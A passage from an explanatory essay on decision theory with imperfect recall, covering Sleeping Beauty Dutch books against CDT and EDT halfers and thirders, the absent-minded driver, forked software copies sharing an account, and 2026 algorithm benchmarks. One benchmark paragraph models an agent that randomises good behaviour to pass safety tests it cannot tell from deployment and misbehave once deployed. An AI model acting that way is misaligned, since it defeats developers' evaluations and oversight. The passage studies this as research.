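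Conitzer found that Briggs also assumes, without saying so, that every waking brings the same information. The proof for EDT halfers fails without this assumption, as we show below.

Briggs also argues for this pairing without using bets. As we saw, 1/3 is the most accurate credence in heads if we total Beauty's inaccuracy over her wakings, and 1/2 is the most accurate if we average it. Being wrong at one waking doesn't cause her to be wrong at another, so a causal decision theorist should count each waking separately and use the total. For an evidential decision theorist, being wrong at one waking is conclusive evidence of being equally wrong at the others. Briggs argues that the total would then give too much weight to worlds with many wakings, so an evidential decision theorist should use the average.

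### Correcting for the copies twice

Thirding and EDT each account for the extra waking after tails, so an agent that combines them counts it twice. Suppose the counterparty charges an EDT thirder 75 cents for the tails ticket at each waking. The agent expects to lose 75 cents after heads and to gain 25 cents twice after tails. It accepts because it values buying at ⅔ × 50 − ⅓ × 75, or about 8 cents. On Sunday the counterparty also offered it a fair bet of 62.5 cents on heads at even money.

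| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: even-money bet on heads | +$0.625 | −$0.625 |
| Monday: ticket on tails for $0.75 | −$0.75 | +$0.25 |
| Tuesday: same ticket | no waking | +$0.25 |
| Total | −$0.125 | −$0.125 |

This is a version of the book that Briggs gives against EDT thirders. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe one from the other side of the bet. Their EDT thirder would sell a ticket on heads for a fifth of its payout, so the counterparty sells the agent a ticket for half the payout on Sunday and buys one back for a fifth on every waking.

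The mistake gets larger with more copies. If tails leads to *n* copies, an EDT thirder gives tails *n*² times the weight of heads. With nine copies, it would pay up to 98.8 cents for a ticket that is safe to buy only at 90 cents or less. If it buys at 98 cents and also bets 58 cents on heads at even money on Sunday, it loses 40 cents however the coin lands.

A well-intentioned developer could build such an agent by training it to bet as if heads had probability 1/3 and telling it to remember that its copies will probably choose as it does. Each piece of advice is sensible on its own, but an agent that follows both is worse off than one that follows only one of them.

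### The white, black and grey rooms

EDT halfers can't be exploited in the original puzzle, but Conitzer found a variant in which they can. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's color, so that a black room follows a white one and a white room follows a black one.

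The counterparty offers two bets:

- Bet 1, on Sunday, costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands Grey.
- Bet 2 costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin lands Opposite. The counterparty offers it whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, and never in a grey one.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
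| Sunday: bet 1 | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday: bet 2 | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday: bet 2 | no offer | +$9 | +$9 | no offer |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Bet 1 is attractive to everyone, because half of $42 is $21. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can exclude only the sequence in which Monday is black and Tuesday is grey. Each of the other three sequences includes exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. The probability that the second coin landed Opposite is therefore 2/3.

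If Beauty follows CDT, she values the payout of bet 2 at ⅔ × 33 = $22, which is less than the $24 it costs, so she declines. If she follows EDT, she reasons that she would face the same problem in the black room, with the colors exchanged, so accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she accepts in the black room too. If the coin landed Opposite, she expects to win $9 twice, and if it landed Grey, she expects to lose $24 once. The bet is worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = $4 to her, so she accepts. She would do the same in the black room, so she loses $2 whatever happens.

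On Sunday, a plan to accept bet 2 in both colored rooms has an expected value of −$3, because it loses $24 half the time and gains $18 half the time. The plan looks better from inside the white room because seeing white rules out the sequence with a black Monday and a grey Tuesday. Of the three sequences in which Beauty enters a black room, that is the only one where accepting the bet there loses money, so she counts her winnings in black rooms but leaves out her losses there.

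An EDT agent is still sure to lose money even if it knows on Sunday what it will do later. It expects to lose $3 on average from bet 2. Bet 1 has an expected value of $1, so the agent buys it too, which turns an average loss of $3 into a certain loss of $2.

Briggs's proof fails here because it treats everything an agent does when it has other information as independent of the present choice, so those terms cancel when the agent compares accepting with refusing. In the colored rooms, an EDT agent thinks its choice in the black room varies with its choice in the white one, so the terms don't cancel.

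### Is a choice in one room evidence about the other?

An EDT agent could escape the Dutch book by denying that its choice in the white room is evidence about its choice in the black room. Conitzer accepts that this would be reasonable given the right background, such as a brain scan showing that entirely separate parts of Beauty's brain make the decisions in the two rooms. But the scan could equally have shown that color has no influence on her decisions, and the Dutch book needs to work in only one such case to be a problem for EDT. Conitzer also thinks it is natural to assume by default that the choices are linked. If we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference between her two sides.

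An EDT agent can accept the bet even if its choices in the two rooms are imperfectly linked. Suppose accepting in one room raises the probability of accepting in the other by *d*. The present bet is worth −$2 on its own, and the other room adds ⅔ × 9 × *d*, so the agent values accepting at 6*d* − 2 dollars. It accepts whenever *d* is more than one third. If the agent expects its two choices to match with the same probability whether it accepts or declines, that probability has to be above two thirds for it to accept.

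A developer can measure this for a software agent by running the same model many times with "white" or "black" in an otherwise identical prompt. I expect many agents to pass the two-thirds mark easily when only an irrelevant word differs. That isn't guaranteed, since the language models that Filbry and colleagues tested sometimes gave different probabilities to two wordings of the same event.

Beauty could also avoid the loss by changing her credences. She could treat her present waking as a random draw from only her wakings in white and black rooms. She would then give Grey a probability of 1/2, value bet 2 at −$3 and refuse it. Conitzer objects that the only apparent reason to leave out the grey room is that nobody offers a bet there, and credences shouldn't depend on which bets are offered.

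Conitzer also gives a version without forgetting, in which two people, White and Black, replace the two colored wakings. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black wakes with probability 1/4, and both wake, in separate rooms, with probability 1/2. They think alike, can't communicate and bet from a joint account. Each gets half of the Sunday bet. White's calculation on waking is the same as before, so both accept bet 2 and the account loses $2 in every case.

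This closely resembles the situation of forked copies with one owner. Conitzer concedes that a sure loss is less clearly irrational when two agents share it than when one agent bears it alone. But the usual excuse, that each agent did well by its own standards, is weaker here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both want the same account to grow. An evidential decision theorist could restrict the theory to cases where an act is evidence about the environment, excluding those where it is evidence about similar decisions, but Conitzer doubts that anyone can draw that distinction coherently.

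### When thirding with CDT is the best policy

CDT thirders avoid exploitation in the colored rooms example, and *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) proves a general result that explains why. (*De se* beliefs are beliefs about oneself, including where and when one is.) In every game that Conitzer calls *additive*, a CDT thirder maximizes its expected total payoff as judged before the start. A game is additive if it meets two conditions. The agent's actions must not affect how often it wakes or what it knows at later wakings, and the difference an action makes to the total payoff must be the same whatever the agent does at its other wakings.

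The proof splits this total into contributions from each waking, grouped by information set. Each contribution is the prior probability of the coin result that leads to the waking, multiplied by the payoff from the action taken there. A thirder's credence in being at a waking is that prior probability divided by a number that is the same for the whole set. So the action with the highest expected payoff by the thirder's credences also contributes most to the total, and since the payoffs add up, choosing the best action in each set gives the best total. Unlike Briggs's proof, this one allows different wakings to bring different information.

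It follows that nobody can make a Dutch book against a CDT thirder in these games. The agent could refuse every bet and end with zero, so a policy that maximizes its expected total can't have a sure loss. This holds only if the agent knows from the start which bets it will get and doesn't forget them, its bets don't affect its later wakings or the results of other bets, and it gets the same offer at all the wakings it can't tell apart.

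A game shows how the other combinations go wrong. At each waking, Beauty presses Left or Right. Left earns her *h* if the coin landed heads, and Right earns her $2 if it landed tails. Always pressing Left earns *h*/2 on average, while always pressing Right earns $2, so she should press Left only if *h* is more than $4. A CDT thirder and an EDT halfer both switch to Left at $4. A CDT halfer switches at $2, because she gives too little weight to tails, and an EDT thirder switches at $8.

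The conditions exclude much of what working agents do. A trading agent violates the first condition if its operator starts extra copies whenever it makes money, or if one copy can spend money on information that later copies will use. The second condition fails whenever a payoff depends on what several copies do together. In one of Conitzer's games of this kind, a CDT agent earns $100 when it could have earned $200, even though the game involves no coin and nobody disputes the agent's credences.

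In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) constructs a sure loss for CDT thirders in a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. If Conitzer's proof is right, Korzukhin's scenario must violate at least one of the proof's conditions. Schwarz's offer from the last section violates the second condition, because after tails Beauty earns $6 only if she says "deal" on both days. Korzukhin blames CDT for letting the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence its decision. Together with Hitchcock's Dutch book against CDT halfers, Korzukhin's argument would make CDT exploitable under either belief rule.

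Conitzer doesn't think the result settles what Beauty should believe. A determined halfer can say that Beauty, once awake, has no reason to care about the total as she judged it on Sunday. That reply is fair for Beauty, but it is less useful to the owner of an account that several copies draw on, because the owner cares about the total.

### Three copies deciding at once

The earlier example of three copies with random bits is a version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's Puzzle of the Hats. The owner in that example was sure to lose if a copy that saw the other two bits match sold the ticket at its new credence of 1/2.

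Bovens and Rabinowicz ask what the copies would do if each wanted the best result for the group and knew that the others did too. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no copy can improve the group's expected result by changing only its own plan. Suppose every copy that sees a matching pair plans to offer the ticket for sale. If all three bits are the same, the sale goes through even if one copy holds back, because the other two still offer. Otherwise, only one copy sees a matching pair, and it saves the group from a loss by holding back. So any one copy can improve the group's expected result by planning to hold back. The only equilibrium in which all the copies follow the same plan is one where none sells, so the book fails.

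A counterparty could respond by offering two thirds of the face value, which is $8 for a $12 ticket that cost $9 before the fork. The group gains $8 from the sale if the bits are all the same and loses $4 if they are not.

| Plan for a copy that sees a matching pair | Expected result of the second trade, judged before the fork |
|---|---|
| Always offer to sell | −$1.00 |
| Only one copy, chosen in advance, may sell | +$1.00 |
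| Each copy offers to sell with probability 0.29 | +$0.41 |

Copies that ignore each other always offer to sell, and together with the $9 ticket this gives the owner a sure loss of $1. If the copies can agree beforehand, they should appoint a single seller. Without an agreement, refusing is no longer an equilibrium, because if nobody else would sell, a copy with a matching pair expects to gain the group ½ × 8 − ½ × 4 = $2 by selling. In equilibrium each copy offers with a probability *p* that makes it indifferent. Selling adds $8 only if the bits are all the same and neither of the others has offered, so ½ × 8 × (1 − *p*)² must equal ½ × 4, giving *p* ≈ 0.29. The counterparty then can't be sure of finding a seller, so it has no Dutch book.

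This reasoning treats the other copies' plans as fixed, as CDT does. EDT copies that can only say yes or no do worse. Each expects any other copy that also sees a matching pair to choose as it does, so it values selling at $2 and refusing at $0. They all sell, and the owner is certain to lose $1.

The credence of 1/2 isn't in dispute here, because each copy knows which of the three it is. If the operator removes the identifiers, a copy that sees two 0s can rule out only the cases in which no copy sees two 0s. That leaves 000, 001, 010 and 100, and the Halfer Rule gives each 1/4. An EDT halfer then values selling at ¼ × 8 − ¾ × 4 = −$1 and refuses. In this case, the identifiers expose an EDT halfer to a loss it would otherwise have avoided.

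### Whether CDT is the wrong rule for Beauty

Some halfers accept CDT and its losses. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a CDT halfer who loses to bets like Hitchcock's is not irrational, only unlucky in her partner, who is herself at the other waking. In its example, Beauty pays $65 on Sunday for a ticket that pays $140 on tails. At each waking she can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. If she always buys, she loses $5 however the coin landed. But if she refuses now and would still buy at the other waking, she ends up with −$65 after heads and +$35 after tails, an average of −$15 by a halfer's credences. Since she can't control the other waking, buying is her best choice even though it loses $5, just as defecting is CDT's best choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin.

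This is right about her options, but refusing is worth −$15 only if she is a halfer. For a thirder, refusing is worth ⅔ × 35 − ⅓ × 65, or about +$1.67, so a CDT thirder in the same position refuses, and CDT traps her only because she is also a halfer.

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (March 2026), Zhang keeps the halfer's credence and drops CDT. The paper is mainly about whether the puzzle is a problem for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but Zhang also argues that CDT is unsuitable for Sleeping Beauty because it normally applies when the things we can't influence are already in the past. In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone has already filled the boxes. But if it is Monday, Beauty's other choice is still to come. This objection seems weak to me. CDT evaluates an act by what it causes, and Monday's choice doesn't cause Tuesday's if Beauty forgets it in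 between. The objection also doesn't apply to forked copies that decide at the same moment.

Zhang also denies that Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss. A CDT halfer who expects to accept at the other waking calculates that she will lose on average whether or not she accepts now. A rational person who saw this would refuse to take part in the experiment or demand that the researchers stop it. That may be good advice for Beauty, but an AI agent usually can't decline to be forked or reset. An agent that can decline does so by judging the whole arrangement in advance rather than choosing bet by bet.

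Finally, Zhang imagines 100 wakings after tails instead of two. A CDT halfer would still accept the heads ticket each time and lose $1,000 in total after tails, which ought to reduce her confidence in CDT. An EDT halfer refuses the ticket however many wakings there are. But a CDT thirder, whose credence in heads falls to 1/101, also refuses it, so the example counts against CDT only for someone who is already a halfer.

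Zhang argues that EDT suits the puzzle better and, given Briggs's Dutch book against EDT thirders, concludes that 1/2 is the right credence. An agent who holds this position can still be exploited in two ways. First, Zhang doesn't answer Conitzer's colored-rooms example, in which EDT agents can be exploited whatever they think about the original puzzle. Second, Zhang agrees with Lewis that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, and Draper and Pust show how to exploit that change with one bet on Sunday and one on Monday. EDT gives no protection against these bets because there is no second waking to count.

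In the table below, "halfer" means a double halfer, because Draper and Pust's bets exploit Lewis's halfer under either decision rule. All the losses fall on a single account that pays for every waking or copy.

| Combination | Bets that guarantee a loss | What the bets require | When the combination is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | Hitchcock's: a bet on tails on Sunday and a ticket on heads at each waking | Some possible worlds contain more wakings that look alike than others | Bets settle separately, and no two wakings in the same world look alike |
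| CDT thirder | Schwarz's "deal", which after tails pays only if Beauty accepts on both days; Korzukhin's book | Schwarz's: a payoff that depends on both choices together | Additive games, with the same offer at all wakings that look alike |
| EDT halfer | Conitzer's colored rooms | Accepting in one room raises the probability of accepting in the other by more than a third | Bets settle separately, and every waking brings the same information |
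| EDT thirder | Briggs's: a bet on heads on Sunday and a ticket on tails at each waking; also the colored rooms | The agent takes its present choice as evidence of its other choices | Additive games in which the agent's choices are no evidence about each other |

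## Making the same choice twice without knowing it

Conitzer's proof that CDT thirders earn the best total requires that each choice add the same amount whatever the agent does at its other wakings. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the *absent-minded driver*, a problem that breaks this condition. A man driving home at night has to leave the highway at the second exit. Getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

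In the software version, an agent can act or wait. If it waits, its operator restores the checkpoint and asks again. Acting in the first run earns nothing, acting in the second earns $4, and waiting both times earns $1.

### The value of randomizing

A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. No fixed rule takes him home, because he follows the same rule at both exits. But if he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and averages 1.25. In general, a driver who continues with probability *p* gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². He averages 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at *p* = 2/3.

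The driver needs a fresh random draw at each exit. If he chose at random in the bar between "always leave" and "always continue", his expected payoff would only be a weighted average of $0 and $1. A software agent can lose the benefit of randomizing in the same way. If its checkpoint includes the state of its random number generator, the restored agent draws the same number again and can't average more than $1.

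For an agent that forgets, randomizing can beat every fixed rule only in problems with *absentmindedness*, where the agent can pass through the same information set twice on one path. J. R. Isbell showed this in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove it again.

### The temptation on the road

Suppose first that the driver can't randomize, so his best plan is to continue, for a payoff of 1. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now prefers to leave, even though he wants the same things as before and has learned nothing, since he always knew he would come to an exit. If he acts on this preference, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

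The conflict remains if he can randomize. Under the plan to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Suppose he now picks a new probability *p* of continuing at this exit and any later one. Given his credences, his expected payoff is 0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*), where the second term covers the case in which he is already at the second exit. This is highest at *p* = 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 from the start averages only 1.

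Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver can't change his plan in this way. Their main claim, as quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's survey of the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), is that at one exit the driver "can determine the action only there". He should therefore treat his choice at the other exit as fixed, at a 2/3 chance of continuing.

| | If this is the first exit (credence 0.6) | If this is the second exit (credence 0.4) | Expected value |
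|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue now | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, leaving and continuing are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. At any higher probability, leaving would look better, and at any lower one, continuing would.

This reply combines CDT with thirder beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein accept it as one reasonable reading but not the only one. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver treat a change of mind as a single event when he will soon face identical circumstances. This is a good question to ask about software, because two runs of one program on the same input have to use the same probabilities. The reply shows that the driver has no reason to abandon a plan he already has, but not how he would find that plan on the road, where leaving and continuing look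 equally good.

Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox depends on thirder beliefs. A halfer gives no extra weight to drives that pass two exits. Since every drive passes at least one, reaching an exit doesn't change the probabilities he gave to complete drives in the bar, and the same plan still looks best. The temptation to change plans comes from combining thirder beliefs with the assumption that a new choice applies at both exits, which is the double counting that makes EDT thirders exploitable. Both pairings that Briggs defends, CDT with thirding and EDT with halving, lead the driver to 2/3.

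Even a thirder who follows Aumann, Hart and Perry values the drive differently once he is on the road. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would consider 4/3, or about $1.33, a fair price for it in the bar but refuse that price at an exit. He values the drive at $1.60 there. A counterparty that could tell the exits apart could buy the proceeds of the drive from him in the bar for $1.34 and sell them back at the first exit for $1.59, leaving him 25 cents worse off wherever he ended up. If the counterparty had to make the same offer at every exit, the scheme would fail, because the driver would gain $2.16 from the trades whenever he got home.

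### Rival answers

Barton Lipman described another way to reason at an exit, in which the driver's choice also governs any later exit but can't change what he did at an earlier one. This reasoning took the driver from continuing with probability 2/3 to continuing with probability 1/3. A driver who had planned 1/3 would revise it to 1/2, and one who had planned 1/2 would revise it to 5/12. The only plan he wouldn't revise is to continue with probability 4/9 and leave with probability 5/9.

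Lipman's assumption fits an agent that can rewrite its own program, because the new program runs from then on. Suppose the agent starts with the best plan, which is to continue past each exit with probability 2/3, and can permanently change that probability at any exit. At the first exit it would pay up to 20 cents to change it to 1/3, which would lower its average from $1.33 to $1.00, not counting the payment. Its owner would do better not to let it edit the program.

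Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reach a third answer by dividing each possible drive into two equally likely time periods. Seeing an exit rules out only the possibility that it is the second period and the driver has already left at the first exit. Conditioning on this gives him credence 1/(1 + *p*) that he is at the first exit, the same as a thirder's. They then choose the *p* that maximizes his expected payoff, (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*). The best value is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Schwarz had already found that an EDT thirder would choose this probability. Milano and Perea say that their argument doesn't depend on EDT, but it applies one choice of *p* at both exits, as EDT would here.

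| Probability of continuing | What the driver assumes at an exit | Average payoff, judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (Aumann, Hart and Perry) | His choice affects this exit only | 1.33 |
| 0.53 (Milano and Perea) | His choice applies at both exits, and his credences change with it | 1.28 |
| 0.44 (Lipman) | His choice applies here and later, but not earlier | 1.19 |
| 0.33 | He revises the 2/3 plan once, in Lipman's way | 1.00 |

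No payoff in this problem is negative, so following one of the rival answers reduces gains but doesn't cause a sure loss. Following Milano and Perea instead of the original plan costs about 6 cents a drive, and following Lipman costs about 15 cents.

Milano and Perea also describe a version in which the conflict disappears. The driver may fail to notice one or both exits, and he drives past any exit he doesn't notice. If he plans to leave at the first exit he notices, he gets home only if he notices the second exit but not the first. When he notices an exit, he can rule out the case where he notices neither. Ruling it out can't change which plan is better, because in that case he ends up at the motel whatever he planned. This version fits an agent that sometimes crashes and skips a step, but not one that runs normally each time and then loses its memory.

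Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents and let chance decide which one reaches the first exit. If both follow the same plan, the only equilibrium is again to continue with probability 2/3. If their plans can differ, there is also an equilibrium in which one always leaves and the other always continues, for an average of $2. An operator could get this result by labelling an agent's two runs A and B in random order and having it wait under A and act under B. The labels carry no information about which run comes first, but they raise the average from $1.33 to $2. With a reliable clock, the agent could average $4.

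### The claim that only one answer avoids a sure loss

Milano and Perea argue that their plan is the only one that is both optimal on the road and safe from a sure loss. Their proof uses two bets on whether the driver gets past the first exit. The counterparty offers one in the bar and the other at every exit the driver reaches, so a driver who gets past the first exit takes the second bet twice.

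Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 and still has credence 2/3, when he reaches an exit, that this is a drive on which he gets past the first one. If he values each bet by its own payoff, he accepts all of these:

| | Leaves at the first exit | Gets past the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| In the bar: bet on getting past | −$2.60 | +$1.50 |
| At the first exit: bet on leaving there | +$2.10 | −$1.00 |
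| At the second exit: same bet | no offer | −$1.00 |
| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

If *p* is his credence in the bar that he will get past the first exit, and *q* is his credence in this when he is at an exit, he is safe from such bets only if *q*/(1 − *q*) = 2*p*/(1 − *p*). This is a sound argument for thirder credences in a driver who values bets one at a time, but it limits only how his credence may change and doesn't determine how often he should continue. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 meets the condition if his credence rises to 4/5 at an exit, as a thirder's does, because (4/5)/(1/5) and 2 × (2/3)/(1/3) both equal 4. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer 0.53 to the answer of Aumann, Hart and Perry.

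The driver's decision rule also changes partway through the argument. He treats his choice of how to drive as applying at both exits, but when he values the bets, he considers only the one at his current exit, reasoning that he has no control over his bet at the other. If he treated the bets as he treats his driving, he would be an ordinary EDT thirder, and the same kind of bets would exploit him.

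The driver might also change how he drives to win the bets, since they are on his own driving. An agent that leaves each choice to a random number generator with fixed odds can't do this, so the proof applies better to software than to drivers.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

Each of the two safe pairings of belief and decision rule gives a general test for plans. Tewolde and colleagues call a plan an equilibrium if an agent following it never finds a reason to deviate when it acts.

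The first test uses CDT and *generalized thirding*, which makes the agent's credence in each decision point of an information set proportional to the probability of reaching it. The plan is a CDT equilibrium if no other action at the current decision point would do better, assuming the agent follows the plan everywhere else.

The second test uses EDT and *generalized double halving*, which is the Halfer Rule applied to complete paths through the decision tree. The agent considers switching to a different action, or a different random mixture of actions, at every point in the set. If no such switch would do better, the plan is an EDT equilibrium.

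Every ex ante optimal policy is both an EDT equilibrium and a CDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse. A graph of a policy's value against the probability of each action shows why. A policy is an EDT equilibrium if no change within one information set, large or small, would raise its value. The value of a single CDT deviation is proportional to the slope of the graph, so a policy is a CDT equilibrium if the graph doesn't slope upwards in any direction the agent could move. This is true at the highest point, but also at the bottom of a valley, where the graph is flat even though changing the policy would raise its value.

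In the driver's problem, the graph has one peak and no valleys, so both tests give 2/3. If a problem has only one information set, as when all the copies see the same thing, the EDT equilibria are exactly the ex ante optimal policies.

### Two copies asked for money

A CDT equilibrium can involve a sure loss. Suppose a counterparty contacts two identical copies of an agent separately and asks each for $1. Under its terms, their owner's account owes a further $2 if only one copy pays. The copies can't communicate, and both want to protect the account.

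| | The other copy pays | The other copy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This copy pays | −$2 | −$3 |
| This copy refuses | −$3 | $0 |

If each copy pays with probability *p*, the account changes by 4*p*² − 6*p* dollars on average, so the best plan is never to pay. But a CDT copy that expects the other to pay will also pay, because the total loss is $2 if it pays and $3 if it refuses. Both copies reason this way, so the owner loses $2 for certain. An EDT copy expects that if it refuses, the other will too, leaving the account untouched. Both EDT copies therefore refuse.

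There are always two copies, so halfers and thirders have the same credences and no belief rule can prevent the loss. The loss doesn't contradict Conitzer's proof, because the game isn't additive, as paying costs the account $3 if the other copy refuses but saves it $1 if the other copy pays. Korzukhin's complaint about CDT applies directly, since each copy pays to avoid the cost of only one paying, even though that outcome can't happen if the copies are certain to choose alike.

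There is also a CDT equilibrium in which neither copy pays, so the result depends on what the copies expect of each other. A CDT copy pays if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to pay. An agent that usually pays the invoices it receives would have good reason to think so. At exactly 75%, the copy is indifferent, and both copies paying with that probability is a third equilibrium. This plan has the highest average loss of any, at $2.25.

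Giving the copies identifiers can remove EDT's protection. Each copy then has its own information set, so there is no absentmindedness, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that the two tests then coincide. Under their definition, an EDT copy that knows it is number 1 treats number 2's choice as fixed, so it is also an EDT equilibrium for both copies to pay. A broader form of EDT, which also links choices in situations that differ only by a label, would still refuse to pay. But in Conitzer's colored rooms, linking such choices exposes an EDT agent to a sure loss, so a developer can't make an agent safe just by telling it whether to treat similar choices as linked.

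### Equilibria at the worst available plan

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the result about optimal plans to agents that someone predicts or imitates instead of copying exactly. The paper treats the prediction as if it came from simulations of the agent, and the agent takes seriously that it may be in one of them.

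In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice with her memory erased in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. She thinks much as Dorothea does, but less decisively. Cooper and colleagues model her as running three simulations of Dorothea for each decision, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea, who is a thirder, has credence 6/7 that she is simulated.

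Dorothea then has three CDT equilibria. Always defecting is worth about 2.08 to her, cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth about 2.19, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68. The second is the best plan available and the third is the worst. The general result also doesn't extend to every case where a small change in the agent's plan can change the prediction abruptly. In some of these cases, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes CDT endorse the best plan.

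*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the idea that an agent controls only its current action to games with several players, and proves that every finite game then has such an equilibrium, even if it has no ordinary one. In one of its games, an absent-minded driver is fleeing a policeman, who can wait at the first exit or at the end of the highway, while a camera catches anyone who takes the second exit. This game has no ordinary equilibrium. But under the most permissive of the paper's four definitions, it has one in which the driver always takes the first exit and the policeman waits there. If she continued once, her plan would have her leave at the second exit, where the camera would catch her. To escape she would have to continue at both exits, but at each one she controls only her current action.

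### How hard it is to find a good plan

A computer can find the best plan for an agent with perfect recall in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the decision tree. The problem is much harder with imperfect recall. The average payoff is then a polynomial in the agent's choice probabilities, such as 4*p* − 3*p*² for the driver, and Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem of this kind. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial. Even deciding whether some plan reaches a given average payoff is NP-hard, including for agents with a single information set, so an efficient method for it would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known efficient method.

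Equilibria are easier to find. The table gives the single-agent results collected in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). PLS and CLS are classes of problems that repeated small improvements can solve, though this may take an enormous number of steps.

| Goal | Moderate accuracy | Very high accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a plan can reach a given payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
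| Find an EDT equilibrium, with a fixed limit on the number of actions per information set | Efficient | PLS-complete |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | Efficient | CLS-complete |

Without the limit on actions, EDT equilibria are hard to find even to moderate accuracy, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They are also harder to check than CDT equilibria. Testing a switch to each single action is enough to confirm a CDT equilibrium. Checking an EDT equilibrium means considering every random mixture of actions, because switching to a mixture may improve on a plan even when switching to any single action does not.

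The easiest kind of equilibrium to compute is therefore the kind that includes both copies paying. Choosing the best of the CDT equilibria is also NP-hard.

### Algorithms and benchmarks from 2026

Until recently, researchers worked on these problems by hand. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmarks in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) and ran eight algorithms on 61 problems, some with more than 10 million nodes. Some problems were random. In others, an agent searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but for privacy has to forget everyone it finds unsuitable.

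A third group represents safety tests. In one simple example, an agent gets 10 for misbehaving once its developer deploys it and 1 for behaving well. The developer may first test it in up to two simulations, which the agent can't tell from deployment, and the agent gets nothing if it misbehaves in either. If each test takes place with probability 4/5, the agent's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, for an average of 2.43. Always misbehaving averages only 2, but it is also a CDT equilibrium, because an agent that expects to fail the next test gains little by passing this one.

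One of the eight algorithms, the commercial solver Gurobi, looks for the best plan and proves it is the best. The other seven look for CDT equilibria. Three of these use forms of gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the plan to increase its expected payoff. Four use forms of *regret matching*, which adds up how much better each action would have done than the current mixture and gives more weight to the actions with the highest totals. The table shows five of the eight algorithms.

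| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value any algorithm found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Basic gradient ascent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (gradient ascent with adaptive steps) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching plus | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |

AMSGrad had an advantage because the study tried 27 settings for it on each problem and reports only the best, whereas regret matching needs no tuning. On a safety-test problem with about 13,000 nodes, regret matching plus took one second to reach the same value that Gurobi reached in more than four minutes. On one with 4 million nodes, regret matching plus took seven minutes and basic gradient ascent took 45 minutes.

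In the paper's main results, the fast methods found the best plan on every problem where Gurobi finished and so identified that plan. On a random problem with 24,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time after finding a plan worth 0.72, while the typical run of the best fast method reached only 0.68. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both gradient ascent and regret matching end up at an equilibrium arbitrarily far below the best plan.

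The starting point can determine which equilibrium a method finds. In the payment demand example, if gradient ascent starts from a plan to pay more than 75% of the time, it produces copies that always pay. If it starts below 75%, it produces copies that never pay. A developer who trained the copies on the account's total, starting from an agent that nearly always pays, could therefore make them pay even more often. Starting from several random plans and keeping the best result would almost certainly avoid this in this case, since three in four random starts lead to copies that refuse.

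## Choosing a policy before the fork

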